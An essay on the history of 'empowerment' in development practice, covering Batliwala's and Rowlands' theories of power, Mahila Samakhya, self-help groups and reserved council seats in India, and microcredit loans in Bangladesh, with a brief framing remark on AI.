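# How "empowerment" lost its concern with power in development practice, and what that implies for AI

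## What empowerment first meant, and what it means to depoliticize it

In international development, empowerment means increasing the power of people who have little, most often poor women. Feminist activists in the global South gave the word this meaning in the 1970s and 1980s, when they helped poor women organize against the people and institutions that held power over them. Aid agencies, governments and banks adopted the word in the 1990s, and many of the activists came to think they had lost control of its meaning. Critics said that programmes now lent women money or trained them to earn it, but left the power of husbands, landlords and officials unchanged. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now promise to empower their users, and some researchers want to make human empowerment the goal that an AI system pursues. Drawing lessons for them from this history requires first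 understanding what the activists meant.

### Where the word came from

*Feminism and the Politics of Empowerment in International Development* (Biewener and Bacqué, 2015) distinguishes two uses of "empowerment". In the older use, which dates from the mid-nineteenth century, a higher authority such as a state or a church gives someone power. In the newer use, from the mid-1970s, people develop the capacity to act and acquire power for themselves. The word still has both meanings, and the difference matters because an authority that gives power can usually take it back.

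Much of the newer sense came out of adult education. Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator, taught poor adults to read by having them discuss their own circumstances, on the theory that people who can name the causes of their poverty can act on them. He called this conscientization. In *The Meaning of Women's Empowerment*, the Indian activist and researcher Srilatha Batliwala (1994) writes that his theory "totally ignored gender", and that feminist teachers who borrowed his method added gender to it and went on from raising awareness to organizing the poor.

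*Women's (Economic) Empowerment* (2021), an essay from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, notes that the word spread in the United States partly through Barbara Solomon's *Black Empowerment: Social Work in Oppressed Communities* (1976). Solomon wanted social workers to see Black clients' powerlessness as the result of other people devaluing their group, not as a personal failing, and to help them overcome it.

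The fullest early statement of empowerment in development came from DAWN (Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era), a network of researchers and activists, mostly from the South, who first met in Bangalore in August 1984. *Development, Crises, and Alternative Visions* (Sen and Grown, 1987) set out its platform. During the United Nations Decade for Women (1975–1985), agencies had assumed that women's main problem was too small a share in growth that was otherwise good for them. Sen and Grown concluded from the decade's evidence that most Third World women had become worse off, with heavier work and less access to income and employment relative to men, and that adding more women to the same process would not help. They wanted new property laws, new labour codes and women's control over their own bodies, and beyond that, land reform, curbs on multinational companies and smaller military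 budgets.

Sen and Grown did not expect those in power to offer any of this. Mass movements would have to force it, and empowerment largely meant that women's organizations had what they needed to do so: money, knowledge, skills, leaders, and a democratic way of running themselves. Sen and Grown considered small income projects scattered and peripheral, but credited them with teaching women how to handle local power structures and press demands.

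By the early 1990s so many organizations used the word, and so few said what they meant by it, that Batliwala spent a year consulting more than 25 of them across South Asia. She restates the result, a document of 1993, in her chapter of Cornwall and Eade's *Deconstructing Development Discourse* (2010). Empowerment, on this definition, is the process of transforming the relations of power between individuals and social groups, and also the result of that process. It requires three shifts:

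- People challenge the ideologies that justify inequality, such as beliefs about gender or caste.
- They change who can get at, and who controls, economic, natural and intellectual resources.
- They transform the institutions that hold the existing order in place, among them the family, the state, the market, schools and the media.

None of these was enough on its own. The document explicitly rejected credit, higher incomes and land titles as shortcuts, years before credit became development agencies' preferred tool.

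Income is not enough to empower women because power, as Batliwala defines it, is control over knowledge and ideology as well as material assets. Control over ideology means the ability to spread and entrench beliefs about how people should live, and a woman can gain assets without gaining that ability. Batliwala points out that middle-class Indian women with good jobs and higher education still suffered beatings and dowry murders.

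Her best example of the process began in 1992 in Nellore, a district of the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where women were learning to read from a primer that told of a poor woman whose husband drank away his wages. They asked why liquor reached their villages at least twice a day while the ration shops ran short of food. Women in a few villages picketed the liquor shops and forced them to close, and the protest spread across the state. The women were also challenging employers, some of whom paid part of men's wages in liquor coupons, and the state, whose liquor revenue had risen from 1.5 billion rupees to 6.4 billion in ten years. Batliwala reports less violence and more money for food afterwards, but she was a sympathizer writing in the middle of the events, and she also records that contractors and local officials had begun to smuggle liquor back in.

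The government had helped to launch that literacy campaign, which points to a tension in Batliwala's theory. She holds that outsiders must set off the demand for change, because subjugated people have grown up believing the order just and seldom start it themselves. But she also holds that empowerment cannot come from the top down. Her solution is for outsiders to bring ideas and information while the women choose what to fight for. Their choices surprised the activists. One collective of women from the lowest castes asked first for a cremation ground, because the upper castes would not let them use theirs. Batliwala admits that groups devoted to raising consciousness could be worse at meeting immediate needs.

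### Four kinds of power

What people mean by empowerment depends on what they mean by power. In *Empowerment Examined*, a study of two programmes for rural women in Honduras, Rowlands (1995) distinguishes four kinds of power.

*Power over* is control of other people. In its simplest form, one person gets another to do something against her will. Political theorists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep a grievance from being raised, and Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, so that they never form the grievance. Rowlands adds that people can internalize this control. A woman whose husband hits her when she voices an opinion may stop voicing opinions and in time believe that she has none, so that he no longer needs violence to control her.

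*Power to* is the ability to act and to open up new possibilities, without dominating anyone. *Power with* is the strength people gain by tackling a problem together. *Power within* is self-respect, and the respect for others that grows out of it. (Rowlands takes the last two from other writers.)

A person can gain some of these kinds of power without gaining others. Elsa, aged 22, belonged to a women's study group in the Honduran village of El Pital. She told Rowlands that the group had made her happier and more confident, and that without it she would be at home knowing nothing. Her husband let her attend, but he would not allow her to become an animator, one of the women who lead the sessions, as she wanted. Asked whether she had thought of doing it anyway, she laughed and said there would be problems afterwards. Elsa had gained power within, and some power with the other women, but her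 husband's power over her had lessened only as far as he chose. An evaluator who measured her confidence or attendance would have recorded a success, but asking who made the decisions would have led to a result closer to failure.

The choice among these meanings has political consequences. If power is only power to, one person can gain it without anyone else losing anything, and a government or a bank can support empowerment without opposing anyone. Participatory Methods' *Empowerment*, an online guide for practitioners, calls this the liberal view and objects that it leaves out power with, power within, and the power built into social structures. Batliwala says bluntly that when women gain power, men lose control over their wives' bodies and movements, and the right to decide alone for the family. She thinks men also gain, because their burdens are shared and they are freed from the role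 of oppressor.

People with little power can also lose when someone else is empowered. In *Can Development Create Empowerment and Women's Liberation?*, the philosopher Ann Ferguson describes a middle-class mother whose consciousness-raising group gives her the confidence to take up a career. To make this possible, she hires an immigrant domestic worker, who gives up time with her own children. "Women's empowerment" describes what happened to the employer but not to the worker, though both are women.

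### Five policies toward women

Like activists, governments and agencies had plans for poor women. Caroline Moser, a social anthropologist who later worked at the World Bank, sorted the government and agency plans into five approaches. In *Third World policy approaches to women in development* (1993), she credits the first three categories to Mayra Buvinic and adds the last two.

| Approach | When it arose | What its planners saw as the problem | What they did |
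|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 1950s and 1960s | Mothers need help to care for their families | Food aid, nutrition lessons, family planning |
| Equity | 1970s | Women are subordinate to men, at home and in the market | Laws and other state measures, from above |
| Anti-poverty | 1970s onward | Women are poor because their countries are underdeveloped | Small projects to raise women's incomes |
| Efficiency | Mainly since the 1980s debt crisis | Development wastes women's labour | More economic participation by women |
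| Empowerment | 1980s, in Southern women's movements | Women are subordinate, and laws from above will not change that | Women's organizations press for change from below |

Later approaches were not necessarily improvements on earlier ones. Equity programmes threatened governments and agencies, most of which dropped them, and Buvinic saw the anti-poverty approach as a toned-down replacement. All five approaches were still in use when Moser and Tinker (1995) reviewed them in *Gender Planning* for a symposium on reproductive health.

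Efficiency and empowerment, the fourth and fifth approaches, matter most for what follows because critics argue, in effect, that empowerment turned into efficiency. In theory the two are very different. Efficiency planners assumed that taking more part in the economy would automatically make women more equal, and they often treated women's time as unlimited. When governments cut health services and food subsidies under the structural adjustment programmes of the 1980s, women made up the difference with unpaid work. Moser found that women in a poor community in Guayaquil, Ecuador, had always worked twelve to eighteen hours a day. The crisis did not lengthen their day, but it pushed them into more paid and community work, which an economist could count as higher participation, and they handed much of the housework to their daughters.

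Yet the two approaches were closer in one respect than the critics acknowledge. In Moser's summary, the empowerment approach treats power less as domination, where women's gain is men's loss, and more as women's capacity to increase their self-reliance. A finance ministry could accept that definition. Part of the meaning that the agencies later gave the word was already present in sympathetic accounts of it.

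### Turning a conflict into a technical problem

To depoliticize empowerment is to treat a conflict over who holds power as a technical problem that services, training or money can solve. The idea owes most to the anthropologist James Ferguson, whose book *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) follows a rural development project in Thaba-Tseka, a mountain district of Lesotho, from 1975 to 1984.

The World Bank and Canada's aid agency were its main funders. Bank staff described Lesotho as a country of traditional subsistence farmers, barely touched by the modern economy, who therefore needed roads, better farming methods and markets. In fact, as Ferguson showed, men from Lesotho had worked in South Africa's mines for generations, and rural families lived largely on their wages. Their poverty had a great deal to do with land lost to white settlers in the nineteenth century and with the terms on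 which apartheid South Africa hired migrant labour. A development project could change neither of these, but it could build roads, so the planners described Lesotho as a country that lacked them.

The planners made the same error about why households kept cattle. They wanted men to sell more livestock and put their reluctance down to backward custom and ignorance of markets. Ferguson found that migrants bought cattle with their mine wages as a store for old age, and that custom let a man turn cash into cattle but seldom cattle into cash. A wife had a much weaker claim on the herd than on cash. Keeping cattle was therefore, among other things, a way for absent husbands to hold on to the family's wealth, and advice on breeding or grazing would not settle that.

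The project did little for farming, but it brought a road, government offices and police into the mountains, and so extended the reach of the state. Ferguson did not think anyone had planned this. He argued that a project can shift power while everyone involved discusses only crops and livestock.

Tania Li, also an anthropologist, calls the planners' step "rendering technical". In *The Will to Improve* (2007), a study of development schemes in Indonesia, she argues that experts define problems to fit the tools they have. They ask what the poor lack and overlook how some people make others poor. Li is less convinced than Ferguson that this keeps politics out, since villagers may reopen questions the experts have closed.

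None of this makes technical help suspect in itself. A village without water needs a pump, and Batliwala insists that a programme must meet such practical needs while also working to improve women's standing relative to men. The problem arises when a programme provides the pump instead of working on women's standing, and still calls this empowerment.

Biewener and Bacqué argue that mainstream programmes do promote power, but of a kind that suits people who act as individual choosers, investors and entrepreneurs, and that this has the depoliticizing effect. They therefore reject the common complaint that the agencies "have taken the power out of empowerment". This seems right. A woman with a loan and a shop can do things that she could not do before. A more precise complaint is that her new abilities may leave her husband's or landlord's authority exactly as it was, which one can check case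 by case.

### When a useful thing becomes only useful

Empowerment has instrumental value when it serves some further aim, such as higher incomes or healthier children. These benefits are compatible with what the activists wanted. Sen and Grown themselves wanted poor women to have incomes, and a funder who cares mostly about the further aim may still do what the activists hoped. Anne Tinker, a health specialist at the World Bank, gave an example in her joint paper with Moser. In the Philippines, the working group that helped develop a women's health project brought about a study of violence against women, which the women wanted and the original plan had not included.

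Instrumental capture occurs when an organization keeps the word "empowerment" but uses another aim, such as repayment or growth, to decide what to fund, what to change and what to count as success. An outsider can tell whether the organization values empowerment itself only when the two aims conflict, by seeing which one it follows.

Family planning shows how the test works. According to Tinker's summary, the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo concluded that stabilizing the world's population depends on empowering women. Suppose a programme is based on that rationale. A woman who gains control over her own childbearing may choose to have fewer children, which also serves the population goal, or she may choose to have a fourth child. The programme puts empowerment first if the staff accept that second choice and the funder still counts her as a success. If they press her to change her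 mind and record her as a failure, population policy takes priority.

This is a working definition for comparing cases, and none of the critics puts it exactly this way. Its weakness is that open conflicts are uncommon, because designers tend to settle them in advance when they choose what to fund and measure. The evidence therefore often has to come from budgets and indicators, or from what happened to activities that served women but did nothing for the other aim.

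Each case therefore raises the same four questions. Whose power over whom was supposed to change? Who set the aim, the people to be empowered or someone acting for them? What did the organization count? And who could hold it to account if it failed those people or did something else under the same name? The first three are easy to answer for the women of Nellore. They wanted to break the liquor trade's power over their households' wages, they chose that aim themselves, and they could count the liquor shops that closed. The fourth is harder even in their case, because the state that had helped pay for their reading lessons also depended on revenue from liquor.

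## India: from women's collectives to savings groups and reserved seats

The Indian government did more for empowerment in the activists' sense than help pay for reading lessons in Nellore. From 1987 it ran a national programme, Mahila Samakhya (roughly "women speaking with equal voice"), which organized some of the country's poorest women to challenge the people who held power over them. By the time the government closed the programme in 2016, it was reaching far more women through savings groups and council seats reserved for women, both of which it also described as empowerment. Batliwala argued in 2007 that these were poor substitutes and had changed little. Researchers have tested both and found better results than she expected. Her complaint about what governments and donors choose to count has proved more accurate.

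### A feminist programme inside the state

An unusual political moment made Mahila Samakhya possible. The Congress party won a very large majority in 1984 and promised a new education policy, and feminist groups took part in the long consultations. The 1986 policy had a section on education for women's equality, and Batliwala recalls in her chapter of *Deconstructing Development Discourse* that she co-designed the programme template of that name. *The political economy of women's empowerment policies in India* (Jha, Menon and Ghatak, 2022) also credits Anil Bordia, a senior civil servant in the education ministry, who brought officials and activists together. The Dutch government paid for research to inform the design and then for the programme's launch. Much of the method came from Rajasthan, where a smaller state scheme had been organizing poor women since 1984.

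The programme began in ten districts. Its staff looked for villages where few women could read and many families were Dalits, whom higher castes had treated as untouchable, or Adivasis, members of India's tribal peoples. They hired local women with some schooling, usually from the same communities, as *sahayoginis*, or facilitators. Each sahayogini helped women form a collective, called a *sangha*, and typically spent six months to a year just gaining their trust. The programme had no deadline or fixed targets. The women decided what to work on, and a sahayogini had to accept their decision even if she disagreed. She never handled their money.

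The staff had small rules for dealing with power inside the village. Women sat in a circle so that nobody appeared to be in charge, and they met in public places, never at the house of a caste leader. One sahayogini told Jha and colleagues that she got members talking about untouchability by asking why they could not eat food from upper-caste households. When they answered that others considered them unclean, she pointed out that they planted and harvested the grain, and asked how their touch could pollute the rice if it did not pollute the crop.

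Most of the sanghas' fights were local and specific. When a landlord threatened to evict a whole community, the women took him to court, won, and rebuilt their huts. A cook who had lost her job because of her caste learned to petition the district magistrate and got the job back. Other women fought over missing ration cards, absent teachers, and trees that a village scheme had promised to Dalits but ended up at upper-caste homes. Some put their own names on their children's school forms in place of the father's, and told administrators who objected that only the mother is a proven parent. The landlord and the cook's employer each lost a power they were used to exercising, which is what the activists meant by empowerment.

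Letting women set the agenda did not always produce feminist results. Some members thought that a rapist should marry his victim, to save her honour. Groups also sometimes had to exclude people to keep their members equal. Sister Sujita, the programme's first director in the state of Bihar, once let a poor Brahmin widow join a meeting of Musahars, one of the most deprived Dalit groups. The widow would not let anyone else speak, and women who were usually vocal fell silent. Sujita concluded that the Musahar women had to meet on their own until they were sure of their own worth.

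In 2014 the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad evaluated the programme for the education ministry. Friends of Mahila Samakhya's *Mahila Samakhya programme* (2015), a letter to the minister, summarizes the results. About 86 per cent of the members surveyed said they regularly attended the village assembly, and in over 55 per cent of sanghas members had run for local office and won. The evaluators cautioned that they could not credit such changes to Mahila Samakhya alone. The letter's signatories also included former directors of the programme and one of the evaluators. Kandpal, Baylis and Arends-Kuenning offer better evidence in *Empowering Women through Education and Influence* (2012). They compared participants in Uttarakhand with women in districts the programme had not reached, and found that taking part increased women's employment, freedom of movement and political participation.

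Mahila Samakhya was odd because a government ran it, so officials were paying women to organize against landlords, employers and sometimes other officials. Aradhana Sharma, an anthropologist who did fieldwork with the programme in Uttar Pradesh, examined how this worked in *Logics of Empowerment* (2008). The programme was half government agency and half NGO. Its staff presented themselves as an NGO to villagers who distrusted the state, and as government to officials who might ignore an NGO.

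Sharma saw dangers in the arrangement. A state that was cutting back could use empowerment as a cheap way to teach poor women to look after themselves. Members also had to learn the state's procedures, so the programme disciplined them while organizing them. But they asked why the programme gave them nothing tangible, and they used what they had learned to press officials for things they believed the state owed them. The project Ferguson studied in Lesotho extended the state's reach, though it was discussed in terms of cattle. The state's reach also grew in Uttar Pradesh, but some of the women learned to use official procedure for their own ends, as the cook did when she petitioned the magistrate and won against her employer.

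### Batliwala's account of the decline

Batliwala's chapter, which first appeared as a journal article in 2007, begins with the movement's successes. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Indian women's groups campaigned against rape, dowry murders and the abortion of female foetuses. Senior officials often supported organizing poor women because organized women helped them deliver services and outdo other states on development indicators. The chapter lists microcredit among the period's achievements because it gave women money that they spent on food, health and schooling. It also lists campaigns for more women on village councils. Both of the later "substitutes" therefore began as part of the movement's work.

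This success led donors to take up empowerment as an aim and a method. They pushed the NGOs they funded to use the word, whether or not those NGOs changed what they did. Governments also took up empowerment after the 1995 United Nations women's conference in Beijing.

By the mid-1990s India had turned to free-market policies, but poor rural voters could still vote a government out, so politicians needed to raise rural incomes. Batliwala thinks most of them also wanted to limit how far empowerment could upset the existing order. They reduced it to two manageable things, self-help groups and reserved seats on local councils. In her view, the groups did little except save and lend. She cites an education department project whose main purpose was to form self-help groups, on the grounds that women's empowerment was "crucially dependent on economic empowerment".

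Finally, donors moved their money elsewhere. They increasingly wanted results they could count, but sanghas chose their own goals, so nobody could say in advance what they would achieve. Activists found that they had to present their work as microfinance, rights or accountability to raise funds. Some donors switched to promoting legal rights, where new laws are easy to count. Batliwala objects that this hands the initiative to lawyers and NGO professionals.

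She calls all this an "experiential account", not an exhaustive study, and says that she championed the older approach. The caveat matters because she had helped to design the kind of programme whose decline she describes, and she gives no funding figures. She also wrote that approaches like Mahila Samakhya's had "more or less disappeared". She allowed in a note that the programme itself survived, but it was actually growing at the time. By 2014, according to Jha and colleagues, it covered 126 districts and about 42,000 villages.

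They do support her account of how growth changed the programme. As it grew, it needed written plans, budgets and evaluations, so it began to hire sahayoginis more for their literacy than for their field experience. After that, only the few sangha women who could read and write well could rise within it.

Her easiest claim to test is that there is little evidence that self-help groups or reserved seats produce lasting change in women's position. She repeats it in a shorter essay, *Putting power back into empowerment*, and adds that both can do harm through debt, heavier workloads and new forms of violence. Her claim about the evidence was reasonable for self-help groups in 2007, but for reserved seats she overlooked a study published three years earlier.

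### What savings groups changed

Pradan, an Indian NGO, spent about 15 years forming self-help groups in Madhya Pradesh, a large, poor state in central India. Its staff had to travel to each village and back in a day, so they formed groups only within a certain distance of each field office, about 30 kilometres on average. Women just beyond that limit had no groups, for a reason unrelated to their interest in politics. *Strength in Numbers* (Prillaman 2017) uses this limit to compare 76 villages inside it with 76 similar villages outside it, based on a survey of 2,152 women.

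In the comparison villages, 21 per cent of women had attended a village assembly in the past year. Attendance was about 16 percentage points higher among members of Pradan's groups. Members were also about twice as likely to have submitted a request for services to the village council. The groups made no difference to voting in village elections, but 95 per cent of women in the comparison villages already voted in them.

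This comparison may be biased because the survey in Pradan's villages covered only women who had joined a group, and they may have been more likely to attend meetings anyway. Prillaman therefore resurveyed some of these villages, sampling both members and non-members. Attendance among all women there was about 7 points higher than in the comparison villages, which implies an increase of 17 points among women who joined, assuming the groups affected only their own members. The main result held, but some lesser ones did not. The effect on requests to the next tier of government disappeared, and women in Pradan's villages were less likely to attend campaign events.

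Meetings opened with savings and loans and then often turned to the women's problems and those of the village. Women told Prillaman that their families allowed them out because they travelled as a group. Crooked Timber's *New Work on Gender and Development* (2024), a discussion of her later book, adds that a group spreads out the punishments its members may suffer for acting together. This is what Rowlands calls "power with", and it came from groups that Pradan had set up for saving and borrowing.

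The groups seem to have helped women less at home than in dealing with the council. Prillaman found no robust effect on income, food security or domestic violence. Members had more say over household purchases and their children's schooling, but not over the household's political decisions, such as how to vote.

Brody and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence more widely for the Campbell Collaboration, an organization that synthesizes research on social policy. They included 23 quantitative studies, mostly from South Asia, and 11 qualitative ones. Self-help groups improved women's economic position, freedom of movement, influence over family size and political participation. The effects ranged from negligible to moderate (0.06 to 0.41 standard deviations). The quantitative studies showed no effect on psychological empowerment, their closest measure of power within. Brody and colleagues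 found no sign that the groups made domestic violence worse. Women in the qualitative studies said that the very poorest often did not join.

So Batliwala was too pessimistic about these groups, though Pradan's record may make them look better than they usually are. Pradan is an NGO with its own field staff, whereas a group that a government department forms to meet a quota may do nothing but lend. Some of the harms Batliwala listed are also real. Jha and colleagues found one village in Karnataka with at least 50 self-help groups, where some women were so deep in debt from belonging to several that nobody in the community would lend to them. In another village, which already had 18 women's groups, most women did not want to join a Mahila Samakhya sangha because it meant yet more meetings.

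### What reserved seats changed

The evidence on council seats is stronger, because officials assigned the reservations almost at random. A 1992 constitutional amendment reserved a third of the seats on village councils, and a third of the posts of council head, for women. Officials chose which councils must have a woman as head by taking every third council on an existing list. Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, compared 54 reserved councils with 107 unreserved ones in Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, and 40 with 60 in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan. Women headed only 6.5 per cent of the unreserved councils in Birbhum and 1.7 per cent in Udaipur.

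Chattopadhyay and Duflo tested whether women council heads spent public money on what women wanted, judging this by the requests and complaints that villagers brought to the council. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Women Policy Makers on Public Goods in India* reports that in West Bengal, drinking water accounted for 31 per cent of women's complaints and 17 per cent of men's, and roads for 31 per cent of women's and 25 per cent of men's. Councils reserved for women put in nine more drinking-water facilities on average, and their roads were in 18 per cent better condition. In Rajasthan, water accounted for 54 per cent of women's complaints and 43 per cent of men's, but women complained less than men about roads. Councils with women heads there invested more in water and less in roads. This difference between the states is the most convincing part of the study, since it suggests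 that the women heads were responding to local wishes and not to a general idea of what women should care about.

This work, which Batliwala did not cite, counts against her argument. The quota changed what councils did and benefited women who would never hold office. Women also brought more complaints to a council when a woman headed it. But the change looked fragile, because in Rajasthan no woman who had won a reserved post won again once the reservation moved to another council.

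People's beliefs also changed over time. For *Powerful Women* (2009), Beaman and colleagues returned to Birbhum and had villagers rate the same speech or description of a leader, changing only the leader's sex. Men who had never lived under a woman head rated the woman as less effective. This bias disappeared among men who had, though they still said they preferred male leaders. Where the law had required a woman head in the two previous elections, almost twice as many women stood for and won council seats as where it never had.

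Beaman and colleagues (2012) then looked at the next generation, using 8,453 surveys of adolescents and their parents in 495 villages. Parents generally had higher ambitions for their sons than for their daughters. In villages that had had a woman head for two terms, this gap was 20 per cent smaller among parents and 32 per cent smaller among adolescents, and girls had caught up with boys in schooling. Young women's job opportunities had not changed, so the most likely cause is the example the women leaders set. Batliwala's definition of empowerment includes changing the beliefs that justify inequality, so these results should count under it, although they come from a single district.

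However, a woman can hold an office without exercising its power. Huidobro, Prillaman and Singhania studied village heads in Gujarat and Madhya Pradesh for *Family Politics*. Almost all the men said they had the final say in their own office, but only 40 per cent of the women said so, according to the Clayman Institute's *Men co-opt women's political authority in gender quota elections*. The researchers sent people into villages to ask for the person in charge. In many villages with a woman head, residents directed them to one of her male relatives. Few of these women had intended to be figureheads, and many felt cheated because they had run for office expecting to govern.

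Chauchard, Brulé and Heinze (2025), in *Inclusive reforms as levers for social exclusion*, distinguish access to power from its exercise, and the quota clearly did more for access. How far husbands are to blame for this gap is disputed. In *Are husbands the problem?*, published in Seminar, researchers who have followed several hundred villages since 2018 deny that interfering relatives are the main obstacle to women officials carrying out better policies.

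Studies have found that councils headed by women built more wells, but also that male relatives make many of the decisions. These findings may differ only because the studies cover different states and decades. But 40 per cent of the women have real authority, which is a large enough share to raise the average. And if women are more willing to bring complaints to a woman's office, even a husband who has taken over her job may hear more about water than his predecessor did.

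The two substitutes, self-help groups and reserved seats, also seem to work better together. The women heads who did have the final say were especially likely to have led self-help groups first. Batliwala treated the groups and the seats as separate, reduced parts of what had once been a single approach, and women in some villages appear to have restored part of that approach by combining them.

### The end of Mahila Samakhya and the income target

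The central government stopped funding Mahila Samakhya on 31 March 2016 and gave no official reason. Five months earlier, Friends of Mahila Samakhya had protested that nobody had consulted the programme's advisory group and that the 2014 evaluators had recommended expansion. They had heard that staff were to negotiate a merger with the National Rural Livelihoods Mission, the government's scheme for forming self-help groups and linking them to banks, and they objected that the Mission's structure was designed for different goals. Cost can hardly explain the closure, since the programme took less than 0.005 per cent of the national budget.

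Ministers made the decision in private, so Jha and colleagues can only infer their reasons. They point to the 2014 general election, which brought in a government hostile to schemes run jointly with NGOs and close to a Hindu nationalist movement that rejects feminism as Western. They also blame a change in what policymakers accepted as evidence. Randomized trials had become the standard, and they suit programmes that pursue the same outcome everywhere, whereas Mahila Samakhya was designed to pursue different outcomes in different places.

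Funding had begun to run out well before the programme ended. Jha and colleagues observed the programme in Karnataka for three years, and for 18 months of that time its staff worked without funding. Some spent their own savings to keep activities going. Training lapsed, and some sahayoginis began to behave like officials and treat the women as beneficiaries.

This part of the history supports Batliwala's argument. It also shows a weakness in the original design, because sangha women had learned to hold landlords and village councils to account but had no power over the ministry that paid for their facilitators.

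The Livelihoods Mission is far larger than Mahila Samakhya was. In 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that the Mission had over nine million groups and nearly 100 million households, with 8.15 trillion rupees in bank credit to date. Kalyani M. estimated in *Save the Mahila Samakhya programme!*, a petition against its closure, that Mahila Samakhya had reached nearly 1.5 million women. Batliwala thought in 2007 that the word "empowerment" had almost vanished from Indian policy, but it has come back. In 2025 the government's Press Information Bureau said the Mission, along with housing and farm schemes, had "empowered women financially and socially".

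The Mission's most prominent goal is now for self-help group members to reach a yearly income of at least 100,000 rupees, or roughly 1,100 US dollars. A member who does is called a "Lakhpati Didi", from *lakh*, meaning 100,000, and *didi*, meaning elder sister. Politicians usually speak of this as the woman's own income, but the rural development ministry defines it as her household's. The income must also look sustainable over at least four farming seasons or business cycles. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a target of 20 million Lakhpati Didis in August 2023, and his government raised it to 30 million in February 2024. In August 2025 Modi said that 20 million women had become Lakhpati Didis.

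A woman who borrows from her group, buys a sewing machine and earns a steady living from it would count toward the target. Sen and Grown would have agreed that this is worth having. But because the ministry counts household income, a woman whose husband earned most of the money, or who handed hers over to him, would count equally. The target would not measure how many hours she now worked, or whether her daughter had taken over the housework, as daughters did in Guayaquil.

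It would also miss most of what the sanghas fought for. The reinstated cook might count, if her wages took her family over the line. It would not count the Dalit women who wanted to use the upper castes' cremation ground, or a village head who took her office back from her brother-in-law. openDemocracy's *Reclaiming feminist visions of empowerment* quotes Sundaramma, who led a women's collective in rural Karnataka, telling outsiders that they could not do much for women economically but could help them to be heard.

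Income is a strange choice of main target, given the evidence on self-help groups. In Madhya Pradesh, Pradan's groups had their clearest effect on women's political participation and no robust effect on income. The government has set a national target for income but none for participation. Defenders of the target could fairly reply that the Mission offers business training and far more bank credit than Pradan's groups had, so it may raise incomes even though those groups did not. The Mission's staff also do work that does not count toward the target, such as an annual campaign against violence toward women.

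Whether this amounts to instrumental capture depends on what happens when the aims conflict. Suppose a group spends a season fighting a landlord and its members earn less as a result. An official with a target for the number of Lakhpati Didis has a reason to steer them back to poultry and tailoring, but the target gives him no reason to help them fight the landlord. Officials may not behave this way, but a count of incomes couldn't reveal it if they did. The ministry could learn a good deal by adding two of Prillaman's questions to its records: whether a member attended the village assembly in the past year, and whether she asked the council for anything.

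## Bangladesh: microcredit and who controlled the loans

The Indian government judges its savings groups by their members' household income. Lenders in Bangladesh used a simpler measure, which was whether borrowers repaid. They made small loans without collateral, known as microcredit, mostly to women in groups, and nearly all the women repaid them. By the early 1990s many evaluators treated repayment and women's steady demand for new loans as signs that borrowing empowered them. Then two researchers interviewed borrowers and found that in many cases a husband or son had used the money. This undermined repayment as a measure of empowerment, but it left open whether the loans did women any good, and researchers have disagreed about that ever since.

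### Why lenders came to prefer women

The best-known lenders are Grameen Bank, which the economist Muhammad Yunus founded, and BRAC, a very large Bangladeshi NGO. Both lent to the rural poor, and their rules excluded households with more than half an acre of farmland. These borrowers had no collateral, so the lenders relied on their neighbours instead. At Grameen, borrowers formed groups of five, and several groups made up a centre that met every week with a bank worker. Each woman paid her instalment in front of the others. If she paid on time, she could borrow more the next year. If she defaulted, the others might lose their own access to loans, so they had reason to pick reliable partners and press anyone who fell behind. Members of BRAC's village organizations also saved, borrowed and repaid together, and BRAC offered them legal education, health care and schools for their children.

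Neither lender began by concentrating on women. Goetz and Sen Gupta, in *Who Takes the Credit?*, report that women made up 39 per cent of Grameen's members in the early 1980s and 93 per cent by 1992. Women's share rose from 34 per cent in 1986 to 74 per cent at BRAC, and from 8 to 59 per cent in RD-12, a government programme with Canadian funding.

The reasons included pressure from aid donors and Bangladeshi advocates for women, and a belief about how women spend money. *Microfinance and Gender Empowerment* (Ngo and Wahhaj, 2008) quotes the chair of the Grameen Foundation in the United States, who said that Grameen had at first wanted only equal numbers of men and women, but then noticed that more money went on food, health and housing when women made the financial decisions. This argument works only if the women do make those decisions.

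Field staff had a more practical reason to lend to women, which was that men were hard to collect from. Bangladesh's state-owned commercial banks, which lent mainly to middle-class male farmers, recovered just under half of what farmers owed in 1980–81 and only a quarter in 1985–86. Men could leave the area until the loan officer gave up, or threaten the officer, whereas women were usually at home and staff found them easier to intimidate. One government field worker told Goetz and Sen Gupta that recovery had improved "now that we are using women as middle-men".

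Repayment came to stand for empowerment through a chain of plausible assumptions. If a woman repaid her loan, she must have earned the money, so she must have invested the loan well, so she must have controlled it. If she then asked for another loan, she must have found the first one worth having. The figures were also readily available, because lenders had to record repayments anyway. Most evaluators measured the income of the household as a whole, so they had no reason to find out which member had spent the loan.

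### Who used the money

Goetz and Sen Gupta had not planned to study this either. They went to Bangladesh in 1993 to study women's experience of credit programmes, and field workers and borrowers told them that women were passing their loans to men. So they compiled detailed histories of 253 loans to women: 106 from BRAC, 55 from RD-12, 53 from Grameen and 39 from TMSS, a women's NGO. They asked who had bought the materials and for how much, who did the work, who sold the product and at what price, and who kept the accounts. Then they sorted the loans by how much control the borrower had.

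| Control | What it meant | Share of loans |
|---|---|---|
| Full | She ran the whole business, including sales | 17.8% |
| Significant | She ran everything except sales | 19.4% |
| Partial | She did much of the work but did not manage it | 24.1% |
| Very limited | She did small jobs, such as washing vegetables for a man to sell | 17.0% |
| None | She neither worked in the business nor managed it, or did not know how the men had used the money | 21.7% |

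Women therefore had full or significant control of 37 per cent of the loans and little or none of 39 per cent. Goetz and Sen Gupta say the 37 per cent may be the more important figure, given how few property rights these women had. The researchers chose the loans to cover a range of groups and loan sizes, not at random, so the percentages apply only to these 253 loans.

Widowed, separated and divorced women, 13 per cent of the sample, were more likely than wives to have full control, though some had handed the money to a nephew or son-in-law in return for a regular supply of food. Women also kept more control when they invested in work that was customarily theirs, most of all in poultry, silkworms and fish, followed by livestock, vegetable plots and rice husking. A woman could sell eggs and milk from her own house, whereas the cattle and grain markets were men's territory. But 56 per cent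 of the loans had gone into activities that men usually did.

Some women kept control even then. A woman who bought a rickshaw could license it in her own name and rent it to a driver for a fixed weekly sum, which counted as significant control.

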